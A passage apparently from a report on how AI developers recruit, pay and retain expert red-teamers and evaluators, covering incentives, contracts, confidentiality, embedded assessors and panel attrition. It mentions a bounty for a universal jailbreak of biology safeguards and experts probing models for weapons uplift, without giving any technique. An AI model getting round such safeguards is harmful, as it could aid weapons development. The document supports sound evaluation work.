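An AI company is also a different kind of sender from the universities and public research institutes that ran most of these surveys. Several letters emphasized who was behind the survey. The emergency physicians read about funding from the National Institutes of Health, and the oncologists got an endorsement from their professional society. A check from an AI company to someone who works on dangerous pathogens may look like an attempt at fraud or espionage, and a scientist at a government laboratory may have to report it or send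 it back. The developer could ask a university or a professional society to write on its behalf, or send the check only after a first reply. Delaying the check would lose much of its effect on attention, however.

Research scientists may not respond to money as practising physicians do. In *Evaluating strategies to recruit health researchers to participate in online survey research*, the health researchers, fewer than half of them physicians, barely responded to payment. Payment can also affect who takes part as well as how many, and the mix matters more on a panel of ten than in a survey of a thousand.

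A developer can test some of this at little cost, because large effects can be detected with small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one from the $2 bill, it would need fewer than 40 letters in each of two groups. For a gain like the oncologists', it would need about 235 in each. Most specialist fields are too small for the larger test, but a large developer could run the smaller one in a single round of recruiting. It should record who finishes the work as well as who replies, because the physician trials have no data on who finishes.

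## Setting pay and terms for longer engagements

A small gift can get a letter read, but a specialist considering several days of work also wants to know what it pays, what they may say about it afterwards and who is liable if something goes wrong. Survey payments are no guide to the fee, because at the emergency physicians' hourly rate, two eight-hour days would cost more than $17,000.

### Known rates on one scale

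Testing work pays much less per hour. Weekday AI's *Biosecurity Research Specialist (PhD)* (2026), an advertisement posted in May for an unnamed client, offered $105 an hour to biologists with a doctorate. micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* offered $50 to $90 an hour for a similar role, although it listed at least five years in the field as a preference.

| Work | Payment | Hourly equivalent |
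|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench baseline | $200 per finished task | about $40 |
| micro1 advertisement | Hourly | $50 to $90 |
| Weekday AI advertisement | Hourly | $105 |
| OpenAI's permanent biosafety post | Up to $320,000 a year, plus equity | up to about $154 |
| University network test | $2,000 flat for at least 10 hours | up to $200 |

The figure for the permanent post assumes 2,080 working hours a year and excludes equity, so the real pay gap between an employee and a contractor is wider. Contractors also pay for their own insurance and pension, and often spend unpaid time on screening. Eight unpaid hours of paperwork would cut the effective rate on a 40-hour job from $105 an hour to $87.50.

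The ABC-Bench biologists earned the least, even though they needed both laboratory and programming skills. Liu and colleagues received 36 submissions, excluded two as incomplete, and recorded 175 hours of work. If the hours cover all 36, people used an average of 4.9 of the five hours allowed, so few seem to have rushed, even though finishing in two hours would have earned them $100 an hour. The network testers were paid much better. Lin and colleagues put the usual rate for professional penetration testers at $60 an hour, and the flat $2,000 would have fallen below that rate only for a tester who worked more than 33 hours.

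Advertised rates don't show whether anyone suitable accepted them. A rate that attracts a recent graduate may be well below what a leading virologist charges for consulting. The easiest way to find out what specialists charge is to ask them.

### Who bears the risk of failure

The form of payment determines who loses money when the work takes too long or finds nothing, and it also affects how people work. The entries in the table are judgements, since nobody has compared these six forms of payment in AI testing.

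| Form of pay | Who bears the risk | What it rewards | Whom it may put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Developer | Time spent, including slow work | People who dislike monitoring |
| Per task | Specialist | Finishing quickly | Anyone unsure how long a task will take |
| Flat fee | Both | Doing a reasonable amount | People who expect the job to overrun |
| Prize | Specialist | Success, however long it takes | People with well-paid alternatives |
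| Retainer | Developer | Being available at short notice | People who can't promise dates |
| Employment | Developer | Staying, and pleasing the employer | People who want to keep their laboratory |

Hourly pay suits open-ended probing because a tester can follow an unpromising idea without losing money, but the developer has to decide what counts as an hour. In the network test, Lin and colleagues measured active time from testers' typing and found that it did not correlate with success. Some testers started a scan and came back later for the results. Paying only for active minutes would have underpaid them for a sensible way of working.

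Paying per task is better for work that someone can check when it arrives. SecureBio pays question writers only for completed questions, so a writer who abandons an idea after four hours earns nothing for those hours. That may be acceptable when most questions take about the same time. Paying per task works badly for grading. A grader who gets $100 per protocol can double their hourly pay by spending 30 minutes on each instead of an hour, and the errors they miss won't show up unless somebody else grades the same protocols.

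With a flat fee, the developer doesn't have to track hours but pays the same for very different results. In the network test, a valid finding cost between $154 and $667 depending on who made it, which may seem unfair to the best tester. But paying per finding could have encouraged people to report many small flaws instead of pursuing a serious one, unless the payments rose steeply with severity, as they do in many industry bounties.

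A retainer pays a specialist to be available. Suppose a developer pays a chemist $3,000 a year to keep 20 hours free within two weeks of any request. That works out to $150 an hour if the developer uses all 20 hours, but it owes the full $3,000 even if it never makes a request. The retainer could still be worthwhile if the field has only three known experts and the release date keeps moving.

### OpenAI's $50,000 prize

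OpenAI's bounty for biological risks leaves nearly all of the financial risk with the tester. It is open only to vetted testers who sign a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To win it, a tester has to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the model's safeguards across a preset biology challenge. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

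Suppose a virologist could instead earn $4,200 from 40 hours of contract work at $105 an hour. The $50,000 prize matches that in expected value if the chance of winning is 8.4% (4,200 ÷ 50,000). When the prize was $25,000, the chance had to be 16.8%. Doubling it should therefore attract people who put their own chances between those two figures. It would do less to attract someone who can earn the network testers' $200 an hour, because they would still need a 16% chance.

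Most people also dislike the uncertainty. Someone who made ten such attempts, each with an 8.4% chance of winning, would have a 42% chance of working 400 hours for nothing. The same hours of contract work would pay a guaranteed $42,000. A tenured professor may be able to treat the prize as a hobby, but a postdoctoral researcher with rent to pay probably can't.

Those who do enter may overrate their chances. If a tester's real chance of winning is 2%, 40 hours of work have an expected value of $1,000, or $25 an hour, less than any rate in the table of known rates. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of entrants or past winners, so an applicant has little to base an estimate on. The discretionary awards are just as hard to value. A 20% chance of a $5,000 partial award would lower the required chance of the top reward from 8.4% to 6.4%, but an applicant doesn't know the likelihood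 or size of a partial award.

The model under test can also change during the work. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the programme after 27 July, as it had said it would, leaving only GPT-5.6. A tester who was close to success on GPT-5.5 then may have had to start again on a harder model.

A prize is a cheap way for a developer to get a successful attempt, but if nobody wins, that is little evidence that success is impossible without some measure of how hard people tried. OpenAI can look at entrants' use of the model, but outsiders can't tell whether there were fifty serious attempts or five brief ones. A developer that wants a convincing negative result could pay a modest fixed fee for a written record of each attempt and offer the prize on top.

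### Deadlines, recognition and goodwill

Journal refereeing is a closer comparison than a survey, because a referee also spends hours on a confidential expert judgement. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at an economics journal. They gave one group six weeks to review a paper and three groups four weeks. They offered one of the four-week groups $100 for meeting the deadline and told another that the journal would publish each referee's turnaround time.

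The median review took 48 days with the six-week deadline and 36 with the four-week one, although referees faced no penalty for being late. The $100 payment shortened reviews by about eight more days, and the prospect of publicity by two or three. None of these measures had much effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. A developer that needs scores before a release date should therefore start with a shorter deadline, which costs nothing.

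Among the referees, tenured professors responded most to publicity and less than others to cash and deadlines. They are probably the referees most like senior specialists, so recognition may matter more to an expert panel than it did to referees on average. Public recognition is also hard to provide, because an expert who has spent a week planning hypothetical attacks may not want their name on a public list, and the developer's security staff may not want it there either. If the expert agrees, a private letter to their head of department could work instead.

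Paying reviewers had a modest effect at a medical journal. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) covers 715 invitations to review for *Critical Care Medicine*, which offered $250 in alternating two-week periods. The offer raised the share of invitees who agreed to review from 47.5% to 52.7%, and the share who submitted a review from 42.2% to 49.8%. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner and were similar in quality to unpaid ones.

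The offer produced about 31 more reviews than the journal would otherwise have received. If the journal paid for all 206 reviews, each extra review cost about $1,650. A developer with a list of 20 chemists might accept that price, but a similar effect would add only one or two people.

Appeals to a person's motives can also raise participation. Stevens and colleagues (2024) emailed 400 health researchers about a 20-minute survey and randomly varied four additions to the message: a promised $50 gift, entry in a $1,000 raffle, a personal appeal that stressed how much the survey mattered to the investigator, and a description of what the reader might gain from taking part. The table gives the share of invitees who completed the survey, calculated from the published counts.

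| Addition to the email | Completed with it | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 gift | 39% | 34% |
| $1,000 raffle | 40% | 34% |
| Appeal to help the investigator | 38% | 36% |
| Benefits to the reader | 41% | 33% |

Stevens and colleagues conclude that inner motives probably drive health researchers more than money does. Their own analysis, which looked separately at who opened the survey and who finished it after opening it, supports that conclusion more than the table does. Among everyone invited, the two payments did about as well as the two messages, and each difference has a margin of error of nearly ten points. The description of benefits worked best without the appeal for help, when 45% of recipients completed the survey, compared with 28% of those who got neither message.

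The raffle offers only weak evidence for some people's worry that payment crowds out goodwill, so that a person who would have helped for free starts to treat the request as a badly paid job. The appeal for help raised the share who opened the survey by about 11 points without the raffle and by only 3 with it, but chance could easily produce that difference. The raffle also did not reduce completion. Among people who received the appeal, 36 of 95 finished with the raffle and 36 of 97 without it.

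The referee experiment is better evidence against crowding out. After Chetty and colleagues stopped paying, the referees who had received cash were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. So a developer has little reason to withhold payment out of fear that it will weaken someone's sense of duty. It has more reason to worry about offering a fee that seems insulting, though none of these experiments tested such a fee for several days of work.

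### Permission, purpose and credit

Many specialists need their employer's consent before they can accept any fee. SecureBio advises contributors to read their employment contracts closely, because clauses against outside work often have exemptions based on time or total pay. If total pay is capped, a higher rate can reduce the hours a specialist is allowed to work. For example, if an employer allows $5,000 of outside income a year, a specialist can work 47 hours at $105 an hour but only 25 at $200. SecureBio will discuss other forms of acknowledgement with people who can't take money.

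Even with consent to do outside work, a specialist can't share everything they know. Weekday AI's advertisement rules out sharing confidential information from any current or former employer. That protects the client, but the scientist has to judge, while talking to a model, which facts came from a textbook and which from an unpublished project. The advertisement also requires applicants to be "U.S. persons" in one of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which excludes most of the world's virologists. It gives no reason, though export controls are a plausible one.

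The contract should also say what the work is for. micro1 advertises work evaluating biosecurity risks, but also says that experts will help train AI systems. Weekday AI lists its role under AI training and doesn't name the client. A specialist who is willing to test a model for dangerous abilities may refuse work that could strengthen them. SecureBio tells its question writers that the questions are not meant for training and that it keeps the data from model developers. A developer testing its own model can't give the second assurance, but it could promise to train on the specialist's answers only to improve safeguards.

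Credit costs little money, and people differ in how much of it they want. SecureBio's contributors can stay anonymous or appear in a paper's acknowledgements, and those who do much more than write and review questions may become co-authors. For an academic, a publication may be worth more than a few hundred dollars. Contributors should be able to decide as late as the end of the project, because a virologist can't know on the first day whether they will want their name on the result.

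### Confidentiality and publication

Confidentiality agreements can restrict people more than they expect. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt lets assessors use their work for research and non-commercial publication, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing, and it sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond. It also makes the outputs of an unreleased model confidential, as well as any work the assessor created with them. This restriction applies only if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, so assessors can avoid it by waiting for the launch. A second excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

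Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not publicly explain, without permission, why a report leaves something out. The second excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, which is narrower than permission to warn a regulator voluntarily. Before signing, a virologist would want to know whom they may tell if they come to believe that the company is about to release a dangerous model.

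These restrictions have affected published work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, noted in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. Some review is reasonable because an assessor could accidentally reveal a security weakness, but review by communications staff is harder to justify for that reason.

### Legal protection and hazardous material

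Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so penetration testers need protection that virologists usually don't. Security researchers call this protection a safe harbour, a promise by the system's owner not to take action against people who follow its rules. The university network test relied on the university's own disclosure policy for its safe harbour. The policy banned destructive or excessively disruptive actions, and the testers had to read it before they started. They also agreed to have their screens recorded, which is intrusive but can protect testers by showing who caused a fault and who stayed within the rules.

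A friendly invitation protects a tester less than a safe harbour does. OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" on its security page and gives the rules of its bounty on a separate page. A tester should rely on those rules rather than the welcome, and should check that they cover the exact system and dates of the test. A safe harbour also binds only the organisation that grants it, so a supplier can still complain if a test reaches its server.

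Testers who probe a model's knowledge of weapons write prompts that look like a criminal's, so an automated filter might suspend their accounts, and a university's network monitors might report them to their employer. A contract can authorise the test, name the accounts the specialist will use and give a phone number that someone answers at weekends.

The agreement should also cover what the specialist produces. A few days with a helpful-only model could leave a biologist with notes that nobody should keep on a home laptop. It must specify which computer to use, where to store the notes, who deletes them, and whom to call if the model gives a more dangerous answer than expected. SecureBio divides its material so that fewer people see all of it. The developer should provide the equipment and pay for the time these precautions take, since a specialist on a flat fee otherwise has a reason to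 skip them.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the findings

OpenAI says it never makes payment for an outside assessment contingent on the results. The bounty does pay based on results, but the two policies are compatible because OpenAI can check a tester's claim to have beaten the challenge by repeating the attempt. Nobody can check an uplift score of 2 that way, so a bonus for high or low scores would corrupt it.

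A fixed fee doesn't remove every incentive to please the developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent assessments, has an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a present evaluation. The same pressure applies to a chemist who wonders whether giving a model a high danger score will keep the developer from hiring them again. A developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance to a set number of engagements, or by letting someone outside the product team choose the panel.

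### What the embedded assessors obtained

In autumn 2026 two developers announced much better terms for organisations that assess them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the rules on publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

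A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks on site from early December, but OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

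The table compares these terms with those for individuals.

| Arrangement | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio question writer | Per completed question | SecureBio decides; the writer chooses whether to be named |
| OpenAI bounty entrant | Up to $50,000, only for success | Confidentiality agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | None | METR decides, with narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce decides, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

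Organisations that take no payment have the most freedom to publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. An organisation with donors can afford this, but a virologist who gives up a week of consulting usually has no such funding. A panel limited to people who can work for free would leave out most of the field.

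Critics think even these terms fall short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say OpenAI delivered far less than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the programme doesn't meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Timing is also likely to cause disagreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal practice in computer security, but it needs a time limit, or a company could delay a report by delaying the repair.

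Individuals hired for two days won't get an office and a route to the board, and most don't need them, but it would be easy to give them the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI has agreed to this for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that agreement as essential. A developer could let each specialist say that they took part, how many hours they had, which kind of model they used and whether the published summary reflects their view. None of that would reveal anything hazardous. It would have helped readers of the Mythos 5.1 results, who know that one of the three chemists gave the model a 0 but can't ask that chemist why.

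## Keeping specialists through repeated rounds of testing

Keeping the same specialists makes it easier to tell whether a model has improved between rounds. Suppose the chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 gives its successor a 2. Anthropic would learn that a sceptic now finds the model of some use. If the 2 came from a new chemist, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the new chemist was easier to impress. When METR ran a second study of AI coding tools, it brought back some of the developers from its first.

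Returning specialists also cost less. If a newcomer needs eight hours of paperwork and four of training before 16 hours of testing, they spend only 57% of their time testing. Over four rounds, the same person would spend 84% of their time testing, provided the developer doesn't repeat the vetting.

### How quickly a panel shrinks

Attrition compounds. If 80% of a panel comes back for each new round, 30 specialists become 24, then about 19, 15 and 12. After k follow-up rounds, the number left is:

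people left = starting panel × (share who return)^k

If 80% of people returned for each round, a developer would have to start with about 73 (30 ÷ 0.8^4) to have 30 left after four follow-up rounds. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, those four rounds would take less than ten months.

| Share who return each round | Left from 30 after four follow-up rounds | Starting panel needed to finish with 30 |
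|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 125 |
| 80% | 12 | 73 |
| 90% | 20 | 46 |

Raising the return rate from 80% to 90% would cut the starting panel by 27 people. If one person in six accepts, as in the RAND and Irregular interviews, recruiters would send about 160 fewer invitations, and some fields have fewer people than that.

Very small panels are fragile even when most people return. At an 80% return rate, a developer with three chemists has a 49% chance of losing at least one before the next round and a 21% chance of having none of the three left after four rounds.

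Instead of starting with 73 people, a developer could start with 30 and add six newcomers in each later round. That would take 54 people and 150 engagements, compared with 246 engagements for the shrinking panel. At 16 hours per engagement and $105 an hour, it would save about $160,000. However, only about 12 of the 54 people would have tested all five models.

### What newcomers do to the scores

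Replacing specialists between rounds of testing can hide a real change in a model. For example, five specialists might score a spring model for uplift, and two newcomers might replace two of them before the team scores the autumn model.

| Specialist | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | left |
| B | 3 | left |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 |
| F | | 1 |
| G | | 1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.8 |

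Every specialist who tested both models rated the autumn model one point higher than the earlier one, but the panel's average fell because two generous raters had left and the newcomers marked harder than the specialists who stayed. The developer can avoid this error by keeping some of the same specialists from round to round and measuring the change only among those who tested both models.

Having the same specialists test both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each specialist's scores for the two models correlate at 0.7. The standard error of the change is √(2 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ n) for n returning specialists, but √(2 ÷ n) for two separate groups of n. With ten returning specialists, the standard error is 0.24. A developer that used new people every time would need about 33 in each round to match that.

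With only three people in the overlap, one odd score matters a lot, so everyone should also score a reference set, such as a fixed set of plans that people made with the spring model. If F and G give those plans a 0, they are stricter than their colleagues, and their score of 1 for the autumn model is a one-point rise, the same as everyone else's.

Reference tasks also show whether returning specialists have changed their standards. Anthropic's uplift scale, for example, sets its zero point partly by what a simple web search turns up, which keeps changing. If a virologist marks the old plans lower in autumn than in spring, their standard has risen. The developer should mix old and new plans without labels and keep some old ones in reserve, since people may remember a plan and repeat their earlier score. Saved plans only check how specialists grade. To check how they probe a model, the developer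 has to keep the old model running and ask everyone to spend a couple of hours with it.

### Refusal, lost contact and leaving the field

When specialists don't return for another round of testing, the developer needs to know why. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participants whom researchers can't find, those who don't answer, and those who refuse. The first two are hard to tell apart in practice, because researchers get no reply whether they used an old address or the participant ignored the message. Specialists can also leave their field, which may make them less useful even if they are glad to help.

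Some of the fullest data on professionals come from Medicine in Australia: Balancing Employment and Life (MABEL), an annual survey of doctors that ran from 2008 to 2018. At its start, the survey invited all 54,750 doctors in a national directory, and 10,498 took part, according to *Turnover among Australian general practitioners*. In *Attrition Bias in Panel Data*, Cheng and Trivedi (2014) followed the 3,906 general practitioners (GPs) and 4,596 specialists among them.

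| Survey | GPs responding | Specialists responding |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| Third | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Fourth | 65.4% | 66.8% |

The largest loss came between the first two surveys, when about a fifth of each group dropped out. Cheng and Trivedi put later losses at 12 to 13% a year, but their counts imply 16 to 18% if returning respondents are excluded. The totals fell more slowly because 23 to 32% of those who missed one year's survey answered the next.

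Lost contact probably explains some of those returns. Doctors who move can be unreachable until the directory has their new address, and in the third survey 8.4% of those who had moved were returners, compared with 5.6% of those who had not. A developer therefore shouldn't drop a virologist who misses one round. It should ask each specialist for a personal email address and the name of a colleague who will know where they are if they move.

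Some doctors stopped treating patients but kept answering the MABEL surveys, and MABEL counted them as retained. They made up 3.7% of the GPs and 4.9% of the specialists who responded to the second survey. Similarly, a virologist who has moved into management can still compare a new model with an old one, but may not recognise an error in a method that came out after they left the laboratory.

The Community Tracking Study, an American panel, re-interviewed 77% of its physicians in its second round. Most of the others declined, according to Cheng and Trivedi, so better address records would have done little to reduce the loss.

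Cheng and Trivedi found that doctors who took longest to return one survey were more likely to miss the next. Among specialists, 21.2% of the slowest quarter dropped out, compared with 12.7% of the quickest quarter. A developer gets the same warning, without running a survey, whenever a tester sends in work late. Less experienced doctors also dropped out more often. So did those who worked long hours, but that link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other differences between doctors.

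MABEL added new doctors every year, and these recruits were harder to keep. About 35% of the specialists who joined in 2009 and 2010 were missing a year later, as were 55% of the GPs who joined in 2010. Many of these recruits were young, which explains part of the difference. If the six newcomers in the earlier example dropped out at the same rate as the new specialists, about four would return for the next round instead of five.

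The survey's organisers also tested which reminders work. In *A randomised controlled trial of email versus mailed invitation letter*, Harrap, Taylor and colleagues (2023) randomised 18,247 doctors in the eleventh survey. For half of them, an email replaced the second of three mailed reminders. The response rate was 35.9% with the email and 37.6% without it. Nearly all of the drop was among GPs, and the half-point difference among specialists could be due to chance. The letter came with a paper questionnaire and the email didn't, so the questionnaire may have mattered more than delivery by post. The trial also included about 3,000 doctors who had never answered any survey, so it is weaker evidence about keeping participants than about reaching them.

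Later users of the data disagree about how well MABEL kept its members. *Increasing doctors working in specific rural regions* reports 70 to 80% retention through 2018, while the study of GP turnover describes substantial attrition over eight surveys. Both can be right if the first figure is a yearly rate, because a group that keeps 80% of its members from each survey to the next has only 21% of them left by the eighth, not counting any who return. A developer that publishes a retention rate should say which rounds it covers.

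Attrition had little effect on at least one result. Among GPs, a 1% increase in hours was associated with 0.43% higher earnings before Cheng and Trivedi adjusted for attrition, and 0.42% after. That is reassuring about earnings, but it is little evidence about panels that collect opinions, where people may leave because of the opinions they hold.

### When dissenters drop out

This danger is greatest in a Delphi study, in which experts answer a question, see the group's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. A developer might use one to settle a disputed uplift score. Suppose six of ten experts give a model a 1, four give it a 3, and the organisers will accept a score once 80% agree. If three of the four dissenters get tired of defending their view and leave, six of the remaining seven experts (86%) agree, and the organisers accept the score even though nobody has changed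 their mind.

The organisers can detect this by checking the first-round answers of the seven who stayed. Six of them already agreed in that round, so the discussion changed no one's mind. Publishing the last known score of everyone who left would also help readers.

Forecasting panels ask experts to estimate the chances of future events, often over many months, and attrition can similarly distort their measured accuracy. If the forecasters with the worst records get discouraged and quit, the panel's average accuracy improves even though no one has become better at forecasting. Comparing the same people's accuracy at the start and the end separates the effects of learning and departures.

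### Why bug hunters move on

Researchers who take part in a bug bounty make no commitment to return. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent security researchers, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). The number of valid reports fell after launch roughly in proportion to time^−0.4, so a typical programme received about 40% as many in its tenth week as in its first. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme.

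Maillart and colleagues explain this by hunters' expected earnings. Rewards rise as a hunter finds more bugs in one programme, but the chance of finding another falls faster, so the hunter can expect to earn more by moving to a new programme. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new hunters instead of retaining those who have already done well. This is good advice for finding flaws, but it would be bad for a series of uplift scores because it would maximise turnover, which makes scores hard to compare.

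They also recommend drawing bug hunters' attention to major updates, which bring new bugs. A new AI model is a larger change than most software updates, so former testers may well come back to test it. A rival company's model launch in the same month could draw them away for the same reason.

In the first survey for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them. Another 159 rated the resulting 54 factors, and 24 gave interviews. The ratings give each factor a "worth", and the chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of both factors' worths.

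Money had the highest worth among the benefits, at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170. Reputation scored only 0.048, so a hunter would rank money above it about 80% of the time. Among the difficulties, slow or missing replies came first at 0.130, and disappointing decisions, such as a downgraded bug, came second at 0.120. Boredom scored 0.050, so a hunter would rank slow or missing replies as the bigger problem about 72% of the time. This is encouraging for developers because they can improve how they communicate.

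These are opinions, collected in 2019 and 2020 mostly from men under 30, and may not match what makes people leave. Akgul and colleagues surveyed people who were still hunting bugs, so anyone who had already quit in disgust was unlikely to answer.

In 2026, AI-generated reports made slow replies more likely. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne stopped taking submissions to one of its programmes because reports were arriving faster than the recipients could assess and fix them. The software project Curl had already left that programme in January.

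If a team can assess 100 reports a week and 400 arrive, after three weeks it has 900 unread reports, or nine weeks of work, with careful researchers' reports mixed in among the rest. Neither account shows that good hunters have left because of such backlogs. But since slow replies were already their biggest complaint, a developer would be wise to give proven testers a separate queue. A private programme with vetted members, like OpenAI's biology bounty, should have less of this problem.

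### What might bring specialists back

Researchers have tested only some of the usual ways of keeping people, and mostly on members of the public who answer household surveys.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt payment and replies | Bug hunters' ratings | Stated preference |
| Telling people what their findings changed | Newsletters in long-running surveys | Tested, with mixed results |
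| Limits on requests | Experiments with survey frequency | Tested, with mixed results |
| Notice of release dates | Hunters' response to new programmes | Customary |
| Retainers | Ordinary consulting practice | Customary |
| Support after disturbing work | Professional concern | Customary |

Prompt payment has the most support from people whose work resembles red teaming. Bug hunters rated easy payment as the most useful feature of a bounty platform. Four of those interviewed said they could tolerate a late payment if someone kept them informed, which takes only an email giving the payment date.

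Paying in advance often helps with a first invitation, but its effect on later ones is less certain. Wagner and colleagues cite research by Décieux and colleagues (2025) in which prepayment raised participation, but consistent payment afterwards was cheaper and better for retention. Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn (2025) found that a larger payment helped only among people who had missed the previous round. A developer could therefore pay reliable testers its normal fee and offer any bonus only to those who missed the previous round.

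Colicchia and colleagues (2012), also in the review, found no sign that extra payments to reluctant participants made them delay in later rounds. The risk that people will hold out for more may be greater in a small field where colleagues compare fees.

Newsletters are the nearest tested equivalent to telling specialists what their work achieved. At least 23 of 26 long-running studies in a British workshop series sent newsletters or similar bulletins, but the evidence that they raise participation is mixed. Versions written for particular groups, such as busy people, have done better. A virologist would presumably care more about a letter saying which safeguard changed because of their finding than a general bulletin, so good feedback may help more than newsletters have. Security staff may object to sharing the details, but even a short note saying that the result was reproduced and the problem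 fixed would tell many testers more than they hear now.

One reason to limit requests is that people who find a study burdensome may be more likely to leave it. In a study by Yan (2025), reported by Wagner and colleagues, participants said after the first interview how burdensome it had been. Of those who felt no burden, 72% took part in the second interview and 76% in the fourth. Among those who felt somewhat or very burdened, the figures were 52% and 57%. The burden may not have caused the whole gap, because people who dislike a study are likely both to find it burdensome and to leave. The gap is still a good reason to ask specialists at the end of each round how burdensome it was.

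In an app-based survey, short questionnaires every two weeks kept response rates higher than full-length ones every four weeks, but another experiment compared the same two intervals and found no overall difference. For red teaming, this suggests that four half-days might be easier to repeat than one exhausting weekend, though specialists such as virologists may not react as survey respondents do.

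Wagner and colleagues mention evidence that participants who received a poor test score were less likely to return. This matters for human baselines, since several of the ABC-Bench biologists appear to have scored zero on one task. A developer that sends people their scores should explain how hard the task was and how their peers did. Otherwise, it may lose the people whose low scores it most needs to compare with later results.

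Developers customarily give specialists notice of release dates, which helps those with lectures to give and experiments to run. But these dates are often secret and often change, so a developer could book a specialist for two weeks and pay a small fee if it cancels. A retainer may keep a chemist on the roster, but it won't make unpleasant work more bearable.

The unpleasantness of what testers have to read deserves more attention than it gets. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop on how to expand red teaming while protecting the people who do it. It identifies well-being as a central concern but offers no data on how testers are faring. The interviews with bug hunters don't provide that data either, because the stress the hunters described came mostly from irregular pay and not from what they had to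 read.

Sensible precautions include describing the scenarios before people sign, letting them refuse a subject, and paying them in full if they stop. Confidentiality adds a difficulty that most distressing jobs don't have, because a biologist who has spent 16 hours planning mass deaths may not be free to discuss it with a partner or a therapist. The contract should name a counsellor the specialist can speak to openly, and the developer should offer a conversation on the last day and another a few weeks later. Some biodefence veterans will need none of this, but if a developer waits for people to ask for help, the only sign that someone needed it may be that they don't reply to the next invitation.

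### When the same people stay too long

A panel can also be too stable. Testers who have worked on four models from one developer know where the earlier ones failed and tend to look there first. They quickly find old flaws that have come back, but can be slow to find new kinds. Maillart and colleagues make a similar point about bug hunters, who bring one set of skills and habits to a programme and find much less once they have tried everything these suggest.

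Suppose each returning tester has a 3% chance of finding a new kind of flaw and each newcomer has an 8% chance. Ten returning testers would then have a 26% chance of finding it, while seven returning testers and three newcomers would have a 37% chance. The 3% and 8% are guesses, and returning testers could have the higher chance if only someone familiar with the model would notice the flaw.

Familiarity can also affect scores. A virologist who saw the first model struggle may be too impressed by the fifth, or may have come to see remarkable help as normal. The reference tasks would reveal some of this. The developer could also compare veterans' and newcomers' scores for the latest model, after adjusting both for how they marked the old plans. If veterans still rate it a full point lower, someone should read the transcripts with both groups to find out what one group is missing.

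The pressure to please the developer also grows as the fees add up. A specialist who works 40 hours on each of four models a year at $105 an hour earns $16,800, about a quarter of a $65,000 salary. The prospect of a job can have the same effect. Maillart and colleagues criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to select people to hire, because researchers would probably change their behaviour to get the job.

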